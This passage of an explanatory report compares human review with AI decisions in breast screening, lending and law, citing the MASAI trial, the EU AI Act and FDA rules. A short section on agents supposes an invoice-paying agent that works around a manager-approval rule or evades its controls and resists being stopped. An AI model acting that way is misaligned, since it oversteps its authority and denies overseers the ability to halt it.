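| AI when confident, otherwise people without its probability | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| AI when confident, otherwise people with its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% |

All the predictions were within 1.6 percentage points of the measured accuracy. People without AI did better than predicted, probably because the statements on which the AI was confident were also easier for people. This slightly violates the method's assumption.

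The best arrangement was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone, and almost all the gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. An uncertain prediction contains little information, so showing people the AI's probability on the cases they decided added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. A statistical formula that combined people's own estimates with the AI's probabilities reached 75.3%, hardly better than simply dividing the cases.

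The gain may not last as AI improves. Using the same method, the researchers estimated that replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, would leave the best arrangement only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. People would still handle a substantial share of the statements, though a much smaller one than before. Delegation by confidence also leaves the AI's confident errors unchecked.

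### Learning to defer

An AI's confidence indicates how likely it is to be right, but not whether a person would do better. Suppose an AI is right on 60 of 100 blurred X-rays and 60 of 100 X-rays that show an implant. A radiologist is right on 55 of the blurred ones and 90 with an implant. If she reads all 200, she gets 145 right, compared with 120 for the AI. If she reads only the X-rays with implants and the AI reads the blurred ones, together they get 150 right.

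Learning to defer is a method meant to find such patterns automatically. Developers train a model on past cases for which they have the human's answer, the AI's answer and the correct answer, and the model learns whether to give each new case to the human or the AI.

Peng and colleagues also mention a method for finding cases that an algorithm cannot tell apart. If two patients have identical records, the AI must give them the same risk estimate. If a doctor's judgment still helps predict which of them will fall ill, the doctor must know something that is not in the records.

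The weak point is the data, because a small hospital may have few cases with known outcomes that both its doctors and its AI have judged. When the hospital updates the AI or hires new doctors, the pattern of errors may change, making the old records less useful.

### The MASAI trial

A hospital can also use an AI's output to decide how much human attention a case receives. The Swedish trial MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) did this with breast screening. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. A second reading finds about 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, but many countries are short of breast radiologists.

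Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or AI-supported screening. In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were supposed to read the images before viewing the marks.

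In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) explain that they showed the radiologists the risk score from the start to exploit the bias that AI introduces. They hoped that radiologists would raise fewer false alarms on low-risk examinations and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones.

The safety analysis covered the first 80,020 women. Screening detected 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.1 with standard reading, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.052). The AI group required 44.3% fewer readings (46,345 compared with 83,231).

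Two later analyses covered all the women. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the cancers found at screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening, either before the next round or within two years.

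| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 29% increase in cancers found was statistically significant, but the 12% fall in interval cancers was not (95% confidence interval: 35% fewer to 18% more). The trial aimed to rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%, and it did. AI-supported screening therefore found more cancers with 44% fewer readings, and was not appreciably worse on interval cancers, the most important measure of safety.

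The rise in sensitivity is harder to interpret. Sensitivity here is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, or 338 / (338 + 82) in the AI group. Screening found 76 more cancers in that group than in the control group, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Random assignment should have given the groups similar numbers of cancers, so many of the extra ones were probably tumors that would otherwise have surfaced later. Finding those early may save lives. Others might never have caused harm, and finding them exposes women to needless treatment. It is reassuring that most of the extra cancers were small and invasive, and that the number of the least aggressive in situ cancers did not rise. The next screening round should show whether the AI group then has fewer cancers.

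The trial shows a much better way to divide radiologists' time than giving every mammogram two readings. It does not show which part of the system helped, because the AI group had risk scores, marked images and a new division of work at once. Breast radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez notes that the trial tested a single AI system in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists (Science Media Centre Spain, *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves*, 2026). Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to adopt AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

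At least one radiologist read every examination in MASAI, so the trial also did not test AI alone. Gommers said in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that the study does not support replacing health professionals with AI. That is correct, but the study also does not show that the remaining radiologist was necessary.

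The interim results by risk score give some indication of what she contributed.

| Risk score | Examinations | Cancers found | Examinations per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | About 5,000 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

If the AI had recalled every woman with a score of 10 and nobody else, it would have found at least 208 of the 244 cancers, but it would have recalled 2,875 women instead of 861. At that threshold, the radiologists mainly contributed by clearing healthy women whom the AI had flagged. The AI alone might have been more competitive at a different threshold.

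### Overriding only obvious errors

A hospital can let the AI decide by default and have a person step in only when its output is plainly wrong. This is the only form of collaboration that the theorem on combining calibrated judgments does not rule out. MASAI included a similar rule: the AI flagged roughly the riskiest 1% of examinations, and radiologists were supposed to recall every woman flagged, except for obvious false positives.

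In the interim analysis, radiologists recalled 189 of the 490 flagged women, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. They cleared the other 301, so the "exception" applied to most of the flagged women. Recalling those 301 as well would have increased total recalls by 35%. Hernström and colleagues cite similar figures from the full trial as evidence that radiologists should make the final decision.

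Most of the flags were false alarms, so the overrides probably helped. Whether the radiologists cleared the right women also depends on how many of the 301 turned out to have cancer.

This arrangement is weak because reviewers can stretch the word "obvious" to cover any disagreement with the AI. A hospital could define the word in advance, for example by allowing an override only if the image belongs to another patient or the AI has mistaken a surgical clip for a tumor. A narrow definition stops reviewers from overturning the AI's correct outputs, but also from fixing any error that looks plausible.

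### Independent readings

If a radiologist sees the AI's answer first, her own reading is no longer an independent check. Some screening programs therefore keep the readings independent and combine them by a fixed rule. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes this arrangement with human readers in Germany, where two radiologists interpret each mammogram independently and a consensus conference may settle difficult cases. An AI can replace one of the two radiologists or act as a third reader.

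The choice of rule matters a great deal. Suppose 60 of 10,000 women have cancer, and two readers, whose errors are unrelated, each flag 75% of the women with cancer and 3% of the others.

| Rule | Women with cancer flagged | Healthy women flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One reader | 45 | 298 |
| Either reader | 56 | 587 |
| Both readers | 34 | 9 |

Flagging a woman if either of two readers is suspicious finds 11 more cancers than relying on one reader, but almost doubles the false alarms. A consensus meeting can then review the flagged examinations and clear most of the healthy women. However, if both readers miss the same 15 cancers, the second reading finds no additional cancers.

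The Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD tested AI alongside radiologists in breast cancer screening of 55,581 women. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that the radiologists read without seeing the AI's results, and that any examination the AI scored above a set threshold went to the consensus meeting, even if no radiologist had flagged it. Two radiologists plus AI did better than two radiologists alone. According to AuntMinnie, one radiologist plus AI did as well as two radiologists and produced fewer false positives.

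AI alone was also on par with two radiologists, but it worked alone only for the first reading. People at the consensus meeting still reviewed what it flagged. They had access to the AI's information at that point, so they could give it too much or too little weight. Keeping the first readings independent only postpones the problem of how to judge a disagreement. Replacing one of two radiologists with AI halves the number of first readings radiologists must do, while adding AI as a third reader saves none.

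### Leaving some cases to the AI

The largest savings come from cases that no person reads. In 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina for eye disease caused by diabetes. It either refers the patient to a specialist or advises another test in a year, and no clinician has to interpret the images. The task suits an AI because the patients, the photographs and the possible answers are narrowly defined.

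Clearly normal scans are another candidate for leaving to the AI. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues found that most of the time savings from AI in radiology came from normal examinations. In MASAI's interim analysis, leaving examinations scored 1 to 7 to the AI would have saved about two-thirds of the remaining readings but missed up to six of the 244 cancers. At the pace Lång and colleagues assume, 50 mammograms an hour, a radiologist would spend about 100 hours on these examinations for each cancer found.

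The AI may lack important information even about these women. Of the 440 recalls among those with scores of 1 to 9, 114 followed symptoms the women had reported. A hospital that left low-risk mammograms to the AI would still need to send anyone with a lump to a doctor.

A radiologist is also a limited safeguard, because people and AI tend to miss the same cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of Transpara used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, but both versions gave it to only about 45% of interval cancers. Some interval cancers could not have been found by anyone. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists re-examined the earlier images for 46 interval cancers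 and saw no sign of cancer in 41% of them.

The main danger is that errors go unnoticed once nobody reads the cases. Diaz-Perdomo and colleagues cite a review in which radiology models' performance fell by an average of 6%, and by 44% in the worst case, when researchers tested them on data from elsewhere. A hospital can have radiologists read a random sample of the cleared examinations, but at the rate seen in MASAI, a sample of 5,000 would contain only about one detectable cancer. The hospital would need a very large sample to show that the rate had doubled.

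### Practice and feedback

Hospitals would have less need to restrict what reviewers see or decide if reviewers could learn when to trust an AI, but feedback alone may not teach them this. In the fact-checking experiment, participants learned the correct answer after every statement but still gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgment. About 29% of the statements they rated as certainly false were true.

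The researchers attribute this almost entirely to overconfidence. Participants gave the AI's probabilities about the right weight but trusted their own information too much. Showing such people how often they are wrong when they feel certain might therefore work better than telling them that the AI is accurate. However, every participant received feedback, so the experiment cannot show how much worse they would have done without it.

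A designer could instead exaggerate the AI's confidence, showing 95% when the true figure is 90%, to offset people's tendency to underreact. The researchers warn that the benefit might fade as people learn that the figures are inflated.

Radiologists in MASAI had longer to learn, and they found out which of the women they recalled had cancer. AI-supported screening found 20% more cancers than standard reading in the interim analysis and 29% more in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists had become used to the system and perhaps trusted it more. Subtracting the interim figures from the final ones gives roughly 7.2 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group after the interim analysis, up from 6.1 before. But the rate under standard reading fell from 5.1 to about 4.6, which learning to use the AI would not explain. There were also only 153 cancers among the later women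 in the two groups, so the change could be due entirely to chance.

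## How should one decide what explanation and human review to require?

The law requires some explanations and some human checks regardless of how they affect accuracy, so a hospital or a bank can choose only among the arrangements the law allows.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act applies its main requirements to "high-risk" systems, which include software that assesses creditworthiness and AI in medical devices. *Article 13* requires developers to make such a system transparent enough for the organization using it to interpret the output and use it properly. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, what could affect its accuracy and, "when appropriate", how well it performs for particular groups of people. Developers must supply information that helps explain an output only "where applicable", so the article does not ban black-box models.

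*Article 14* requires oversight measures that suit the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. The people in charge must be able to override an output and to stop the system in a safe state. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for police and border control.

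The organization using the system also has duties, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*. The organization must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. Before first use, public bodies and lenders that score creditworthiness must write an assessment describing their human oversight and complaint procedures.

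Under Article 86, people who believe a decision has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring, but not AI that is high-risk only because it is part of a medical device.

These duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that lawmakers have postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for listed uses and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the law firm Cobalt, they did so because technical standards and official guidelines were not ready.

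The postponement may not apply to the right to an explanation. The amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* delays only the first three sections of Chapter III, and the right is in Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. Formally, people have therefore had the right since August 2026, but it is unclear how useful it is yet, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the rules that define them are among those delayed. Systems already on the market when the duties begin will be exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030.

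Article 22 of an older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), restricts full automation. With several exceptions, it gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Green (2021) points out in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that, under a literal reading, any nominal human involvement avoids this restriction. An organization therefore has a reason to employ someone who approves everything. European regulators say, however, that token human involvement does not count.

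In the United States, an explanation can determine whether medical software counts as a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a nonbinding guidance document, lists four conditions that software must meet to avoid device regulation. The software must not analyze medical images or signals, must work from medical information such as test results, must support a health professional's decisions, and must let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. To meet the last condition, FDA recommends describing in plain language how the developers built and tested the algorithm, and showing what is missing from the patient's record. The guidance also warns against information overload, which seems to have distracted people from the three bathrooms in the apartment experiments.

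Software for urgent decisions cannot meet the last condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time to review anything. The FDA regulates a program that predicts deaths in hospital from near real-time measurements to trigger immediate care, but it does not intend to enforce device rules against one that estimates a patient's risk of complications in the 90 days after a lung transplant.

### Whether anyone has to show that review works

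None of these European provisions requires evidence that human review improves decisions. The accuracy figure in Article 13 describes the AI alone. Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", which a regulator could interpret as a demand for evidence, but it doesn't specify a test. The FDA's guidance mentions usability testing only "in some cases". Usability testing would show whether clinicians can follow the basis of a recommendation, but clinicians who follow it perfectly might still make worse decisions.

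A narrower American rule, eCFR's *Radiological computer-assisted diagnostic software for lesions suspicious of cancer*, comes much closer. It requires manufacturers to show that their software improves readers' performance and to report how the software performs on its own. The first requirement tests for augmentation, but the rule doesn't require complementarity, so a manufacturer may sell a program that would be more accurate without the doctor. Still, the required tests cover the human alone, the assisted human and the AI alone. If manufacturers ran all three on the same scans, the FDA could see with little extra work whether the doctor's review had raised or lowered the AI's accuracy.

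### Green's critique of oversight rules

Green surveyed 41 laws, bills and official documents on human oversight of algorithms in government. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 required human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. None required testing the people and the algorithm together before use.

Green argues that people mostly cannot do what human oversight policies expect of them, citing evidence like that in earlier sections. He argues that requiring oversight also does harm, because it makes a bad algorithm look safe and shifts the blame to whoever operates it. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial-recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the vendors, who chose the system, more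 responsible than the detectives.

Courts have relied on oversight in the same way. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score if it is not allowed to change any sentence.

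Under some official guidance, decisions count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. This gives reviewers a reason to disagree for the sake of it. Suppose an AI is right in 95 of 100 cases and a reviewer feels obliged to override 15. Even if she corrects all five errors, she also overrides ten correct outputs, and accuracy falls to 90%.

Green proposes that agencies justify each algorithm in writing, supported by experiments on how people use it, and get public approval before using it. For decisions that need little discretion, he would let a trustworthy algorithm decide most cases, and he warns that too much human involvement could make the results worse. If a decision needs discretion or the algorithm may not be trustworthy, he would have people decide, with the algorithm's help only where research shows a benefit.

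Green's evidence supports his demand for testing more strongly than it supports pessimism about the results. About 10% of the bail judges did better than the algorithm, and radiologists did better than the AI when the AI's predictions were uncertain. Green himself cites a study in which child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania caught many of an algorithm's errors, and he calls the scope for improvement an open question.

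His default may also lead to avoidable errors, because the agency keeps deciding without the algorithm while it gathers evidence and waits for approval. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people with AI usually did better than people without it, even where they did worse than the AI alone.

Green adds that even effective oversight would be harmful if it made an unjust algorithm harder to criticize. Making the algorithm more accurate, which he recommends, could be harmful for the same reason. If a use is unjust no matter how accurate the system is, the remedy is to ban it, as he also proposes, regardless of the quality of the review.

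### When lower accuracy does less harm

Most of the evidence against human review concerns accuracy, which counts every error equally. Suppose a hospital tests an AI on 1,000 patients, with and without a reviewer.

| | Ill patients missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 10 | 40 | 95% |
| AI with reviewer | 5 | 70 | 92.5% |

The reviewer prevents 5 misses and adds 30 false alarms. If a miss is *k* times as bad as a false alarm, total harm is 10*k* + 40 without her and 5*k* + 70 with her. Review therefore reduces harm when a miss is more than six times as bad as a false alarm.

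Doctors' own choices imply very different values of *k*. The 10% threshold for ovarian tumors puts *k* at about 9, which is high enough to make the review worthwhile. The recommendations of the radiologists in Agarwal's experiment implied a *k* of about 2, and at that value the review does harm.

The cost of the reviewer's time makes review harder to justify. If a false alarm costs $200 in further tests and each review costs $10, reviewing 1,000 patients costs as much as 50 false alarms. Review is now worthwhile only if a miss is more than 16 times as bad as a false alarm.

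The hospital should also check whether it could get the same benefit by lowering the AI's threshold. If the AI alone could miss only 5 patients while raising 60 false alarms, it would match the reviewer on misses and raise fewer false alarms than she does, whatever the value of *k*. For a fair test, the hospital should compare the two at the same number of misses, as Angelova and colleagues compared judges with the algorithm at the same release rate.

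### Reasons for review that accuracy leaves out

**Appeal.** People affected by a decision often know facts that are missing from the system's data, such as that a debt on their file belongs to someone else. Letting them ask for a review also directs reviewers to cases where an error is more likely. If a bank's model is right 95% of the time, an officer who reviews every case raises accuracy only if he is more than 19 times as likely to override a wrong output as a right one. If he reviews only appealed decisions and 20% of those are wrong, he needs to be only more than 4 times as likely.

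People also need an explanation to appeal, as the European consumer organization BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026). Green objects that appeals put the burden on people who may lack the knowledge or means to use them, and who suffer the harm while they wait. Appeals also can correct only errors that the victim can see, such as a refused loan but not a missed tumor.

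**Responsibility.** People want someone to answer for a serious decision, and a named reviewer seems to provide that. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an error she had little power to prevent. She protects the company and its technology, as the front of a car protects the passengers by crumpling. It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible only if she had the time, information and authority to prevent the error. A radiologist who reads 50 mammograms an hour has 72 seconds for each. If that is too little, the managers who set the pace are responsible.

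**Changed conditions.** A reviewer may hear of a change, such as the closing of the polluting factory, long before the statistics show a problem. But a regular audit may detect the effect with less effort. If a hospital checks 200 random cases a month and the error rate doubles from 5% to 10%, the expected number of errors in the sample rises from 10 to 20. Chance alone rarely moves the number by more than 6, so the hospital would probably notice within a month or two. An audit works this fast only if the right answers are available quickly, and a bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays.

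A system that sometimes makes disastrous errors can still get through a test of 3,000 cases without making one. If the true rate of disastrous errors were 1 in 1,000, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none.

Human review protects against such errors only if reviewers catch them. A hospital can test this by planting known serious errors among a reviewer's cases and removing them before they affect anyone. A reviewer who catches 45 out of 50 probably has a true detection rate between 79% and 96%. Some disasters take less work to prevent. For example, a fixed dose limit will block a tenfold overdose without anyone reading the other prescriptions.

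### Agents and the power to stop them

An AI agent may take twenty more steps in the time a person needs to check one. Reviewing each output is then impractical, and being able to stop the agent is more useful. Stopping the agent also requires less knowledge than overriding it, because the reviewer doesn't need to know the right answer, only that something is wrong and that the agent can halt safely.

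Microsoft proposes to give up some performance to protect this power. Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), a draft published in September, ranks human control above completing a task. Under the draft, a model must accept being shut down and must fail a task rather than work around the rules. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that Microsoft wants the draft to guide its model development from 2027.

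Consider an agent that pays a company's invoices. Some payments need a manager's approval, and the manager is away. An agent that followed the draft would leave those invoices unpaid, even if it had found a way to approve them itself. Suppose this delays 50 of 1,000 payments, at a cost of $100 each, and that working around the rule would have sent two payments to fraudsters. Waiting for approval costs $5,000, so it saves money if the two fraudulent payments average more than $2,500.

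Nobody has a reliable figure for how often working around a rule ends badly when an agent is new, which strengthens the case for being able to stop the agent. If a company has underestimated the danger, it can halt the agent and limit the damage, but it may not get the chance if the agent evades its controls. Halting also helps only if someone notices the problem in time or an automatic trigger stops the agent. A written code does not guarantee obedience, so a company would still have to test whether its agents stop when told to.

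### A procedure

These considerations suggest an order of work for any organization that plans to use AI in serious decisions.

1. **Measure the accuracy cost of interpretability.** Fit readable models and a strong black-box model to the organization's own data, and compare them on new cases. If the difference is too small to matter, use the readable model. If it is large, decide what an explanation would be for. Finding faults before use, checking the facts in one case and giving someone grounds for an appeal call for different explanations, and a black-box model can sometimes support the last two.
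2. **Test the human alone, the AI alone and the assisted human on the same cases.** The reviewers should be the people who will do the work, with the time that they will really have. In a random sample of 1,000 patients, a fall from 10 misses to 5 could easily be chance. The test should therefore include extra ill patients, with the results then adjusted to the usual rate of illness. Because people miss more when the target is rare, the organization should confirm the results in ordinary use.
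3. **Price the errors.** Do this before anyone sees the results, or people will be tempted to pick the price that favors the arrangement they already prefer. Include costs that fall on patients, applicants and others outside the organization.
4. **Choose the arrangement with the lowest total harm,** unless the law or one of the reasons above rules it out. The main choices are full review, review of the cases that the AI refers, and an audit of a sample combined with a right of appeal.
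5. **Retest when the model changes,** and also when the reviewers or the population change substantially.

The same 1,000 patients can illustrate the fourth step. Suppose the AI could refer its 150 least certain cases to the reviewer, leaving 6 misses and 45 false alarms in total. Each review again counts as a twentieth of a false alarm, and the audit covers 50 cases. The last column expresses harm as a number of false alarms, counting each miss as nine.

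| Arrangement | Misses | False alarms | Reviews | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 5 | 70 | 1,000 | 165 |
| Review on referral | 6 | 45 | 150 | 106.5 |
| Audit and appeal | 10 | 40 | 50 | 132.5 |

Review on referral is best here, and it remains best for any value of *k* between 2.5 and 67.5. Below that range the hospital should rely on audit and appeal, and above it on full review. People who disagree about whether a miss is 9 or 30 times as bad as a false alarm can therefore still agree on the arrangement. (The audit is also worth more than the table shows, because it may reveal a fault that the hospital can fix.)

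### A breast-screening program

A program choosing a model to read breast scans should include an interpretable network in its comparison, because one has come close to the best models. If a black box still finds clearly more cancers, heatmaps are a poor reason to trust it, since they did not reliably protect clinicians from a biased model. The program would do better to require test results for each scanner type and age group, and marks on the image that a radiologist can check.

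The interim results of the MASAI trial imply that recalling every woman with the top risk score and nobody else would have more than tripled the recalls and missed 36 of the cancers that screening found. Unless the extra recalls had revealed more than 36 cancers that the radiologists missed, no weighting of missed cancers against unnecessary recalls would justify removing the radiologist from the high-risk examinations at that threshold.

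The price of a reading does matter for low-risk examinations. Among women with scores of 1 to 7, there are about 5,000 examinations for each cancer found, so readings at $5 each cost about $25,000 per cancer. A program that could find more cancers with that money, for example by inviting women who have never attended, should leave these examinations to the AI and send any woman who reports a symptom to a doctor. Radiologists should keep reading these examinations if the program has no better use for their time.

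Women can't appeal when a cancer is missed, because they don't know about it, so the screening program needs its own checks. When doctors diagnose a cancer between screening rounds, the program should check what score the AI gave the earlier examination, because random samples of low-risk examinations contain too few cancers to be of much use. The program should also repeat the analysis when the software changes. A later version of the AI used in MASAI gave the top score to more of the cancers found at screening, so the value of reading the low-risk examinations may have fallen.

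Regulation leaves some of this to the program. The US rule on cancer software lists tests that manufacturers must complete before sale but does not mention monitoring afterward. When FDA revised a similar rule for image analyzers, a commenter asked it to require data from clinical use (Federal Register, 2020). The EU AI Act's duties for medical devices do not start until August 2028.

### A bank that lends to consumers

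A bank has good reason to expect that an additive model would lose little accuracy. On the FICO loan data, one did at least as well as boosted trees and a neural network. If the bank's own data give a similar result, it should use the additive model. It can then show a refused applicant which facts it relied on and how many points each one took off her score. This would also provide much of the explanation that Article 86 requires.

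The second step is difficult because the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. It can compare loan officers with the model at the same approval rate, using the loans each would have approved. If the officers see only the facts the model already uses, the studies of bail judges and hiring managers give little reason to expect routine overrides to help. Audit and appeal is then the natural choice, as long as the bank can rely on an exception to Article 22. If it can't, an officer must take a real part in each decision, but the bank can still tell its officers to look for wrong data and new information instead of second-guessing the score.

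Putting a price on each error shows why the bank might not offer appeals voluntarily. Suppose that 200 refused applicants appeal, of whom 100 would repay and 100 would default. The officers approve 60 of those who would repay and 20 of those who would default. A default costs the bank €5,000. Refusing a good borrower costs the bank €500 in lost profit and costs the borrower €1,500, because she has to borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. Each appeal takes €50 of staff time.

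| | Bank only | Bank and applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 60 good borrowers approved | +€30,000 | +€120,000 |
| 20 loans that default | −€100,000 | −€100,000 |
| Staff time | −€10,000 | −€10,000 |
| Total | −€80,000 | +€10,000 |

The appeals benefit the bank and its applicants together but cost the bank €80,000, so a bank that counts only its own money will not offer them unless the law requires it. But a default also hurts the borrower, and if that harm averages more than €500 per default, the appeals do more harm than good on these figures. The bank could improve the result by having officers overturn a refusal only when the applicant shows that a fact was wrong or missing, which should let through fewer loans that default.

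When the bank retrains its model, it will have repayment records only for the people it approved. To check whether its refusals are still justified, it could approve a small random share of the applicants the model would narrowly refuse and see how many repay.
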